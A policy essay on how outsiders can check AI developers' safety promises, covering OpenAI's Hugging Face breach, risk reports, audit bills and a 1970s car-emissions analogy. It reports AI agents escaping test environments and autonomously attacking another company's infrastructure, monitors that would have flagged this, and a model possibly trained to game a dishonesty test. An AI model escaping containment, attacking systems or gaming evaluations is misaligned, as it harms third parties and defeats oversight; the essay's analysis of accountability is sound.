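Under the framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards and security standards. On 7 August the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra, which had played no part in the breach, was Critical. It paused the Astra work that didn't meet its new security controls. By 18 August some training and evaluation of Astra met the controls, but "a significant number of workloads" were still paused.

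This is less than a complete halt, though it isn't necessarily a breach. OpenAI could argue that the duty began only when it confirmed that Astra was Critical, around the start of September. That fits poorly with its practice in February, when it activated the safeguards against misuse because it couldn't rule out High. A better argument is that the wording lets development resume once OpenAI has *specified* adequate standards, and doesn't mention implementing them. But elsewhere the framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, so specifying them can't be the whole duty.

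To settle this, a reviewer would need the date on which OpenAI approved the new standards and a log of all work on Astra up to that date. Neither is public. The check covers wording and procedure, so it can't show whether the partial pause made anyone safer.

### Could OpenAI have done more?

The Hugging Face case is unusual because there is some public evidence about feasibility, most of it from OpenAI. In a technical report on 26 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had missed, or failed to act on, several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). CyberScoop reported that OpenAI also ran its automatic review system on records of the incident and found that the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI therefore had reasons to use a tool that could have alerted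 it.

OpenAI also found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. This is weaker evidence that the company could have avoided the breach, because a test of how well a model can hack has to remove some restraints or it will understate the danger. Monitoring doesn't have this drawback, since it can raise an alarm without making the model less capable.

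By 18 August, OpenAI required a new monitoring system for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that used tools and involved models at least as capable as Sol. It estimated that monitoring would use roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. An evaluation that used $1 million of computing would therefore need about $200,000 more, which is a lot for routine work but easy to justify for a model trained to hack with its filters off. OpenAI introduced the requirement within weeks of the breach, so the time needed to set up monitoring also seems a poor excuse for not having done it earlier. A reviewer would still have to allow for hindsight and ask how serious the earlier warnings looked to staff at the time.

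METR and Redwood Research, another safety research organisation, published a 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's report. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, so their review did not cover the handling of warnings from weeks earlier.

### What officials did

Officials first considered whether OpenAI had to report the hack to the state, not whether it had followed its framework. In August a deputy director of California's emergency services office told a hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI asking for more details, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena.

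On 16 November, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about how closely it contained and monitored its models. He also alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous.

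The first page of the complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. A court could probably decide whether OpenAI's assurances were misleading, or whether its tests endangered the public, without deciding what "all severity levels" means. The case may therefore test OpenAI's risk judgement and the feasibility of better safeguards more directly than the argument over the framework did.

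OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta also complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages, while the company calls its dealings with his office constructive.

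### Promises about documents and scores

Outsiders can much more easily check whether a company has kept a promise to produce a document. Under the Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI published in May for legal purposes, each new model should receive a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control. In September, Midas pointed out that the public safety reports for three releases, including GPT-5.6 and Astra, contained no tiers. Forlini (2026) confirmed this in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*.

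OpenAI again said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It also pointed to its Preparedness Framework, but according to Midas, that framework contains no assessment of loss of control, so it can't replace the missing tier. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers without publishing them, and a regulator would have to decide whether that was enough. The check covered only procedure, and Astra's risks may have received careful attention under other headings.

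Google has had two disputes of this kind. In March 2025 it opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public about three weeks before publishing the model card, a short document on the model's tests and limits. Nobody disputed the dates. Google called the release experimental, and the disagreement was over whether an experimental release should count as a release.

The second dispute was over a new version of Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode in February 2026. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". The new version scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a Google spokesperson first told Midas that evaluations of the older model applied, then that the company had run additional ones. A week later Google released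 Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggested that Deep Think had been running on a new model.

Such a jump seems clearly material, so the trigger was probably met. Google may have kept its promise if the additional evaluations were adequate. Google hadn't published them, so outsiders could check the wording but not the procedure or the risk.

The clearest breach may be xAI's. Its August 2025 framework ruled out deploying a model that was dishonest at least half the time on the MASK test. A week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. Gallagher reports xAI's defence as being that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Anyone can check this defence against the text of the framework. The case for such an exception is weak, because coding models often act on their own, and a dishonest one could do more damage than a dishonest chatbot.

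A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. This was within the limit, but a reviewer might wonder whether xAI had made the model more honest or only trained it to do better on the test.

### Anthropic's review of itself

Anthropic found four lapses in the first year of its policy. It finished tests three days late, replaced autonomy tasks without updating the policy, and had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold safety margin. Some of its tests also left out basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts.

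The fourth lapse is the most worrying, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models, and found that all four lapses "posed minimal risk". That may well be right for the models of 2024, but it is Anthropic's assessment of its own conduct.

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, since outsiders would probably have missed most of it. Its remedies are less reassuring, because it dealt with three of the lapses at least partly by changing the policy, and with the fourth by keeping better track of gaps in its tests. A company should change a rule that proves impractical, but if it always responds to a lapse by changing the rule, it will have a good record of compliance whatever it does. The review checked whether Anthropic had followed its procedures, and the judgement of the risk was based on Anthropic's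 own evidence.

### Outside reviews of risk judgements

METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports are a different kind of check. They ask mainly whether the company's argument about risk holds up.

The first was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. It gave METR both the full and the redacted drafts, so the reviewers could judge what the redactions would keep from the public. They still had to take many of the company's statements on trust.

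In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's 11 February sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 and a revised draft from 3 March. METR thought the evidence was generally clear but that some parts needed more analysis (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026). It expected Anthropic to bring the public version into line with the March draft. The changes give readers a better report, but anyone checking the decision to release the model should use the February version, because a later improvement doesn't show what the company had established at the time.

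METR also wrote two reviews of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report, one of the text as it stood on 27 April and one that allowed for expected changes. It criticised the staff survey but agreed that the risk was very low. That conclusion covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models. METR noted that neither the report nor its reviews applied to Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model that Anthropic already had.

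### Which promises could outsiders check?

| Case | What the check tested | What public evidence settled | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, Grok Code Fast 1 | Procedure | The score was over the limit | Whether the limit covered coding models |
| OpenAI, missing risk tiers | Procedure | Three safety reports had no tiers | Whether OpenAI assigned them privately |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Wording, procedure | The model card came after the release | Whether an experimental release counted |
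| Google, Deep Think | Wording, procedure | Performance rose sharply | What the additional evaluations covered |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | Wording, risk judgement | Internal monitoring had admitted limits | Whether the clause applied |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face models | Wording | The models attacked another company on their own | Whether they were Critical |
| OpenAI, Astra | Wording, procedure | Some development continued | When OpenAI had specified its standards |
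| OpenAI, monitoring before the breach | Feasibility | An existing tool would have flagged the conduct | How serious the warnings looked at the time |
| Anthropic, 2024 tests | Procedure, risk judgement | The company admitted four lapses | How much they affected the results |
| Anthropic, sabotage and Risk Reports | Risk judgement | What METR thought of the arguments | What the redacted evidence would show |

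Public evidence was most useful for checking promises about a date, a document or a score on a named test. Even then, the company could usually argue that the promise didn't cover the model in question, so companies that promise a precise number also need to specify exactly which models it applies to.

Promises that depended on a capability were much harder to check, particularly where the developer had no good test for it. Gallagher also quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, on the "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls, but an outsider would struggle to confirm that because the company makes these judgements in private.

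Feasibility was the hardest to check from outside. The evidence in the Hugging Face case became public because an outside company detected the attack and OpenAI then investigated itself. If the agents had failed to get in, the public might never have learned that a tool that could have flagged them already existed.

A developer can also pass a check because it promised little. Gallagher thinks Anthropic would probably pass an audit against its Frontier Compliance Framework, the document it wrote for SB 53, because the framework contains risk tiers but no binding safeguards.

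These few cases can't show how often developers keep their promises, because they include only those that became public. Nobody has counted the promises that developers kept or broke without public notice. OpenAI appears most often, but it has also disclosed a great deal and has attracted the most scrutiny since July. KQED found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed models escaping containment, but other companies' models may have escaped too. According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Most of those incidents have never had a public review, and some may not have involved a broken promise.

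## Who reviews developers, and what can reviewers see and do?

So far, most outsiders who have checked developers' promises have worked from public documents or relied on the company's cooperation. They couldn't demand logs, question engineers or delay a release. The EU's regulator can now do some of this, and pledges and bills in the United States would give other reviewers a role.

How much a review can achieve depends on who appoints and pays the reviewer, what they see, what question they have to answer, what the public learns, and what happens if the findings are unfavorable. The table compares six arrangements. The last two come from a bill that Congress has not passed.

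| Arrangement | Who appoints and pays | What the reviewer sees | Question | What the public gets | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, outside review of a Risk Report | Anthropic, with its trust's approval; no rule on pay | The report, almost unredacted | Is the risk analysis sound? | The reviewer's written comments | Nothing automatic |
| Anthropic, yearly compliance review | Anthropic | Not fixed in advance | Did the company follow its main procedures? | No promise to publish | Nothing automatic |
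| White House accord | Each company | Not fixed in advance | Are the models safe? | No promise to publish | Nothing automatic |
| EU AI Office | The European Commission, with public money | Documents, and the model itself | Does the company meet its duties, and is there a systemic risk? | Depends on the case | Demands to reduce the risk or withdraw the model; fines |
| FRONTIER Act (July), compliance audit | The developer; the fee can't depend on the result | Everything reasonably necessary | Did the developer substantially follow its framework? | A summary and a redacted report | Possible lawsuit by the government |
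| FRONTIER Act (July), licensed verifier | The developer, from a licensed group | Everything reasonably necessary | Do the model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk? | A summary and a redacted report | Recommendations; referral to the government if danger is imminent |

### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic calls outside review of its Risk Reports an experiment, because no established organisations or procedures exist for it. The company must obtain a review only if the report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses its automated research threshold and the public version is so heavily redacted that readers couldn't meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that a report is that heavily redacted. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted text and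 could object if none of these four does so. The trust can also request a review of any Risk Report.

The policy's summary table suggests a broader requirement, listing Risk Reports "subject to external review" for the automated research threshold without mentioning redactions. According to a footnote, this column only summarises commitments made elsewhere, so the narrower rule probably applies. The difference could soon matter because Anthropic based its November finding that it had met the threshold on expected future models. If no existing model has crossed it, the next Risk Report might not get outside review unless the trust requests it or the company volunteers.

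A reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and neither may the individuals doing the work or anyone above them in the organisation. None of these people may be a relative, partner or housemate of anyone at Anthropic. The company must consult its board on the choice of reviewer and get the trust's approval. It also wants reviewers who have reasons to be candid, which rules out, for example, teams whose revenue, reputation and success "depend entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies. A firm that earned 80% of its income from AI developers would pass that test. The minimum rules don't mention a stake in a rival, although the general ban on conflicts of interest might cover it.

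Anthropic sends the report to the reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the trust, and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Their comments may arrive up to 37 days after the directors first see the report, and by then the executives will usually have approved it. By the time a reviewer finds a serious flaw, the model may have been in use for weeks. Anthropic says it will try to work towards finishing the outside review before the board's, and may require this later.

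The reviewers see everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons. They comment on whether the report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, where they disagree and what would reduce the risk. They also assess the redactions, including whether any hidden passage bears on their disagreements. Readers who can't see the evidence can therefore at least learn whether it matters. Reviewers must keep confidential information secret but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. The policy doesn't oblige Anthropic to answer the comments or act on them.

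The yearly third-party review is narrower, covering the policy's main procedural commitments. A reviewer could find that a Risk Report came out a month late, but not that its conclusion was wrong. Anthropic's detailed conflict-of-interest rules apply to reviewers of Risk Reports, and the policy doesn't extend them to this review.

### Auditors by New Year's Eve

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which had bought xAI earlier in the year) signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Its four commitments had no deadlines. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed deadlines with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December 2026 each company should have formed an internal safety team, hired an external auditor and announced a timetable for technical controls. By 31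 January 2027 it should have set minimum internal standards for those controls.

The controls are partly a response to failures like the Hugging Face breach. They should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent committee of each board meet by the end of January to review compliance.

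Awkwardly, each company will hire its auditor a month before it has to settle the standards that the auditor might use. The company also writes those standards, so an auditor who checks only against them will be enforcing the company's idea of care, much as SB 53 does. The accord is voluntary and, as Stan points out, sets no date for the auditors to finish, so an auditor hired on 31 December could still be negotiating access the following summer without anyone having broken the accord.

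The accord could still do some good, because once six companies are paying auditors, none of them can easily call an audit impractical. But two weeks before the signing, a coalition of advocacy groups told the Senate that voluntary arrangements were not enough. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), one of the groups that signed it, the coalition complained that such commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". It asked for mandatory, independent audits against standards set by the government.

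### What the EU's AI Office can demand

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, can review developers without being invited. Since August it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, starting with demands for documents and information. If these aren't enough, or if the office is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model through a programming interface or to the source code. A scientific panel can prompt an investigation by sending the office a formal alert.

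The office can then tell a company to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses access or ignores the demand faces the same maximum fine as one that breaks the underlying rules.

The office can demand that a company reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, and the company can offer binding commitments instead. The office doesn't approve models before release. A company that has signed the Code of Practice must send the office a report on each new model by the time the model goes on the market, so the office will do much of its reviewing while people are already using the model.

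The Act and the Code set the standard, which is that measures must be appropriate and the remaining risk acceptable. Because signatories write their own risk tiers, the office has to decide how readily to accept those tiers.

### The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers

In July 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would create a licensed profession of AI reviewers. The bill provides for two kinds of review. One is a yearly audit of whether a developer has substantially complied with its own framework. It would apply to developers that over three years had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI. The auditor and the developer could have no financial interest in each other.

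The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce. The verifier would judge whether a developer's framework, monitoring and safeguards are good enough, which the bill defines as ensuring that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

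That standard does not consider feasibility. Suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits and carries a 1% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $10 billion. It would pass even if its developer had refused to spend $10 million on a safeguard that would halve the risk. Even the Hand formula would require that safeguard. But a model with more risk than benefit would fail even if no better safeguard existed, so in that case the bill is stricter than a duty to do what is feasible. The verifier also has to estimate the benefits, and the developer has the best data on them and an interest in a high estimate.

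A verifier would report at least every six months, to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to say how it will respond to any recommendations, and the verifier would then have seven days to say whether that response is adequate. If the verifier decides a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, a provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90 days, which the Secretary could renew only on a new finding.

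A finding that falls short of imminent danger would have much less force. A developer could face penalties of up to $1 million a day for denying a verifier access, missing a deadline or misleading the government, but the bill doesn't list failing to follow a recommendation as an offence. Unless the Under Secretary's regulations covered this, a developer could reply on time that it disagreed, publish the redacted report and carry on without following the recommendation. ARI objected that the July text let developers decide whether to release seriously dangerous models.

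Daniel King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill because it doesn't write detailed technical standards into law, where they would soon be out of date. Licensed verifiers can change their methods as models improve. This is a good reason to let verifiers choose the tests, but not a reason to let developers ignore the results.

Trahan published a summary of a revised bill on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service. The biggest change is that the revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet*. The July text would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers to publish information about catastrophic risks, submit to audits or report incidents, and its official summary named the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The revised bill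 still relies on private verifiers, gives the government power to block dangerous models and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version, though Trahan says they are still talking.

The bill's slow start is less harmful because the bill keeps state laws in place. ARI had warned that the July version would override state laws immediately, while a market of verifiers would take years to set up. The July text allowed 180 days for writing the licensing rules. Even if the first licence had been issued right after those 180 days, the largest developers would have had another year to hire a verifier.

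### Approval before release, or inspectors inside

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, whereas under FRONTIER they could release a model unless someone stopped them. An unfinished review would therefore delay a release under MONITOR. Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR as a full licensing regime that in effect formalises the Trump administration's current approach. Private verifiers would conduct the reviews under this bill too.

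A rule that applies at release would not by itself cover the most capable model in the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI was using that model only internally. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican, would cover such models by placing government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal as well as external use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

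The draft would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, limit how fast a developer's models improve and require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use this to ban fully automated AI research. They consider SAFE the strongest of the three bills. Most of it would not take effect for 18 months, but the Secretary's emergency powers to halt a model would start almost immediately.

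| Proposal | Who examines the model | Standard | How the government stops a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Licensed private verifiers | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Emergency order, if catastrophic risk is imminent |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Private verifiers | No binding federal safety standard | Power to block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers | Whatever approval requires | Withholding approval |
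| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Safety standards set by the government | Secretary of Commerce blocks the model |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators without a licence | Imminent catastrophic risk, as the test for blocking | Proving the risk to a court |

The last row describes a bill that Anthropic circulated confidentially in Congress until Politico published it on 16 October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is today. The Next Web reported that the draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic replied that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

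The most important difference from FRONTIER is that Anthropic's draft would require the government to go to court first. Under the July text, the Secretary could suspend a model and then justify the order at an expedited hearing. Under Anthropic's draft, the model would stay in use while the government made its case. Involving a court early has some merit, since a government that can block a model on its own authority could use that power to punish a company it dislikes. But if the danger is imminent, even a few days of argument could be too long.

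The draft also falls well short of Anthropic's own preference for having third parties decide which safety arguments are adequate, because its evaluators would need no licence and the government could act on their findings only by winning a case in court. FRONTIER's July text had its own weakness here, since it made emergency orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

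### How far should a reviewer defer?

Two reviewers with the same access can reach different verdicts because one defers more to the developer's judgement. Suppose a framework limits the yearly chance that someone steals a model's weights to 1%, and the developer goes ahead after its security team estimates the chance at 0.7%. A reviewer with the same evidence would have estimated 1.5%.

If the reviewer makes its own judgment, the developer broke its limit. If the reviewer asks whether the decision was reasonable, the developer probably passes, provided competent experts' estimates range from about 0.5% to 2%. If the reviewer checks only procedure, the developer passes as long as someone made an estimate and the right executive signed it.

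Judging afresh isn't always best, because the reviewer's 1.5% is also an estimate, made by someone who knows the company's systems less well and may know how the decision turned out. Asking whether the developer's estimate was reasonable avoids this problem, but when evidence is thin, nearly any estimate is defensible. If a developer makes ten such decisions and chooses the lowest defensible figure each time, every decision will be reasonable but the risk will be far higher than it claims. A reviewer who defers on single decisions should therefore also look for a pattern of low estimates across them.

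Courts often defer to government agencies because the agencies have expertise and answer to the public. A developer has expertise but also profits from the decision, so it deserves only part of that deference. The US Supreme Court set useful conditions for deference in Kisor v. Wilkie (2019), a case about when judges should accept an agency's reading of its own rules. The rule must be genuinely ambiguous, and the reading must reflect the agency's considered judgement rather than a position adopted for convenience in a dispute. OpenAI would get little deference under that test for the reading of its cybersecurity clause that it published with the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. The reading would deserve more if OpenAI had set it out in a dated internal memo months earlier.

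How much a reviewer should defer to the developer depends on the question. A reviewer can judge for itself what a promise means, whether a test was run and whether a deadline passed, because the developer has no special insight into these. For forecasts and engineering trade-offs, the reviewer should ask only whether the developer's judgment was reasonable, provided the developer wrote down its reasons before it knew the outcome. The developer has no claim to deference on how much risk the public should bear, because that isn't a technical question.

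By this measure, Anthropic's yearly review defers too much to be the only check, though it suits routine duties. The outside reviewers of its Risk Reports can disagree with anything in them, but their disagreement doesn't change the decision. FRONTIER's verifiers would judge a framework's adequacy from scratch, while its compliance auditors would check only for "substantial" compliance, which allows small departures. SAFE goes furthest, because the government would set the standard and test the model against it.

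### How much does a reviewer need to see?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send requests to a model and read the answers. White-box access lets the auditor examine the model's internal workings and retrain it, which can reveal abilities that ordinary questioning does not. Outside-the-box access lets the auditor see training data, documentation and the developer's internal evaluations.

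The access a reviewer needs depends on the promise being checked. Black-box access is enough to check a score on a named test, such as xAI's limit on dishonesty. A reviewer who suspects that a model is hiding an ability will probably want to look inside it. To find out whether OpenAI could have monitored its models before July, a reviewer needs project plans, warnings and interviews, and might not need access to a model at all. Reviews of feasibility therefore depend on the kind of access that a model-testing contract is least likely to include.

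Accountants distinguish between "limited" and "reasonable" assurance. After a limited assurance review, they state only that nothing came to their attention to suggest the accounts were wrong. Reasonable assurance takes more testing, and they then state that the accounts are right in all important respects. An AI company that publishes a clean limited assurance report can easily give the impression that it has met the reasonable assurance standard. AVERI, a research institute that promotes AI auditing, has proposed four levels of assurance for AI companies, from audits over a limited period to continuous checks meant to hold up even if a company is trying to deceive the auditor. METR's reviews of Anthropic could not have supported the highest level, because METR has had to take some of the company's statements on trust.

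FRONTIER's July text handles reviewers' access fairly well, and AVERI's Nat Purser praised its "strong auditing provisions" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. Verifiers would have access to unredacted material, staff and systems, and their report would have to describe any significant limit on that access. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late without records made at the time. The bill would require developers and verifiers to keep assessment reports and supporting material for five years. This would preserve the evidence a verifier used, but not an engineer's doubts about a safeguard if nobody wrote them down.

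Secrecy also limits what reviewers can do with their access. Under the July text, a developer could make compliance auditors work on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. These protections are sensible for a description of how the company guards its weights, but a limit on notes could make it nearly impossible for an auditor to compare two years of decisions with three versions of a framework. Restrictions on licensed verifiers would have to meet a stricter standard and be "narrowly tailored". The bill would also let officials challenge a redaction in the public report and have the Under Secretary compare it with the original text.

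### Who would do the work?

A reviewer chosen and paid by the company under review has a reason to be lenient. Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification, welcomed FRONTIER as the start of a competitive marketplace of verifiers. Competition may produce better tests and lower prices, but developers are the customers, and some may choose the verifier they expect to be most lenient.

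The best evidence on how the way auditors are chosen and paid affects their honesty comes from a two-year experiment on pollution audits of industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Plants normally chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For some plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then cut their pollution. An AI safety case is much harder to recheck than a pollution reading, so rechecks would work less well for AI, and random assignment and central payment might matter even more.

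FRONTIER's July text relies on licensing rather than random assignment or central payment. A verifier could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. That gives verifiers a strong reason to report problems, and perhaps to recommend every safeguard they can think of. The bill also protects them from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so the threat of losing the licence would have to be their main incentive to verify carefully. Congress's audit office would report each year on whether the verifiers were still independent of the industry.

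Government evaluators don't risk losing a company's fees, but those who work inside a company for years may come to see its problems as the staff do, or hope for a job there. Rotating them between companies would help, but each newcomer would have to learn unfamiliar systems.

A shortage of qualified people makes review harder. Many of those who know how a frontier developer works have been employed by one and may still own its shares, so a strict rule on financial interests excludes some of the best candidates. The EU's Code lets a signatory go ahead without qualified outside evaluators if it has searched for them and found none. This is realistic, but a company could also use the exception after offering too little money or access to attract anyone. A regulator could ask to see the terms it offered. FRONTIER would let verifiers subcontract specialised work, such as testing for biological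 risks, so that a few experts could serve several verifiers. Each verifier would remain fully responsible for the results of the work it subcontracted.

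## Can feasibility be assessed without relying on the developer's estimates?

A developer that wants to leave out a safeguard usually knows better than anyone what it would cost and how long it would take. It also has an incentive to overstate both, because a high cost or a long delay may excuse the omission. If a reviewer accepts its estimates without checking them, the developer in effect sets its own standard of care.

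A developer's estimates can be too low as well as too high. Engineers who want a project approved may promise their managers that it will be quick, and the company's lawyers may later tell a regulator that the same project would take years. A reviewer with access to internal documents can compare these estimates with each other and with what the company has told investors and customers. These all come from the developer, so for independent evidence a reviewer can look at what peers have done, suppliers' quotes, engineering studies, government tests and the accuracy of past forecasts. American officials used most of these in the early 1970s, when carmakers said they couldn't meet new limits on exhaust emissions.

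### The 1975 car-emission limits

In December 1970, the US Congress required cars from the 1975 model year to emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and unburned fuel (hydrocarbons) than the rules for 1970 models allowed. *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), a ruling on those limits by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, records that legislators saw them as "drastic medicine" and meant to force companies to invent something better. A manufacturer could get one extra year from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) only if it established that effective technology was not available.

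In spring 1972, four American manufacturers and Volvo asked for the extra year. The EPA had data on 500 test cars, including 116 run by companies that made catalysts and similar devices for cleaning exhaust. Only one car had met both limits, and none had run the 50,000 miles the law required. The EPA's head, William Ruckelshaus, still refused the request. He adjusted the companies' results and predicted from them that the manufacturers could comply by 1975.

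Congress had also arranged for an independent opinion from the National Academy of Sciences. In January 1972 the Academy found that the technology to meet the 1975 limits was "not available at this time", but thought the larger manufacturers might be able to meet them under certain conditions, such as a supply of low-lead petrol. By February 1973, the National Academy of Sciences (1973) said that meeting the limits "may be" feasible. Its definition of feasibility was demanding, requiring that companies be able to mass-produce a system and keep it working in customers' cars at reasonable cost.

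By then Honda, a small Japanese carmaker better known for motorcycles, had an engine that met the limits without a catalyst. The spark plug lit a small pocket of fuel-rich mixture, which then ignited a much leaner mixture in the rest of the cylinder. *Honda Motor Company's CVCC Engine* (Abernathy and Ronan, 1980) reports the EPA's 1972 test results.

| Pollutant (grams per mile) | 1975 limit | Honda, low mileage | Honda, high mileage |
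|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1.96 | 2.57 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 3.1 | 0.81 | 0.98 |

Time's *Honda Comes Clean* reported that Honda's engine was the first to pass all the EPA's tests for 1975, and that the company immediately stopped asking for a postponement. Most of the industry had believed that no current technology could be this clean and still give acceptable performance and fuel consumption.

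Detroit's engineers replied that Honda's engine design suited only small cars, burned 25% more fuel and lost 25% of its power. Honda then rebuilt a Chevrolet Impala's V-8 engine to the same design, and the car's emissions fell below the limits while it used slightly less fuel. By July 1973, Ford and Chrysler had both bought access to the technology.

Honda had shown that a clean, usable engine could be built, but not that the whole industry could build ten million of them by 1975. Ruckelshaus made this distinction in April 1973, when he reconsidered the request after the court had sent it back to him. The U.S. Senate's *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973) records his finding that engines like Honda's could meet the limits, but that manufacturers could switch only a fraction of their output in time. He granted the extra year, set stricter interim limits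 for the whole country, and made California's tight enough that new cars there would need catalysts. California bought about a tenth of the country's new cars, so every manufacturer would gain experience without risking its entire production.

After further postponements, the original limits took effect in 1980 for hydrocarbons and 1981 for carbon monoxide. The carmakers were therefore wrong about what engineers could achieve, but at least partly right that putting the technology into every car would take time.

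### What peers have already done

A working safeguard at one developer is strong evidence that it is possible, but weaker evidence that another developer could afford it. A reviewer needs to know how well the safeguard works and whether the two companies differ in ways that affect its cost. A company's own subsidiaries can be the most useful comparison. General Motors (GM) argued in 1973 that it had no alternative to catalysts, while its German subsidiary Opel was mass-producing a diesel car that met the emissions limits. The EPA's technical staff called GM's position "somewhat puzzling".

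A reviewer learns much less about a safeguard's feasibility from finding that no peer has it than from finding one that does. In 1969, the US Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers for allegedly conspiring to delay emission controls, and the case ended in a settlement. Companies may hold back by agreement or out of habit, and in either case a survey of them shows only what they have chosen to do.

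In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) quantified peer comparison by taking the best score that any company had achieved on each criterion. A company that adopted every leading practice would score 51%, almost three times the median of 18%. They concluded that higher scores are feasible, since one company's commitment is evidence against another's claim that the same commitment is impractical.

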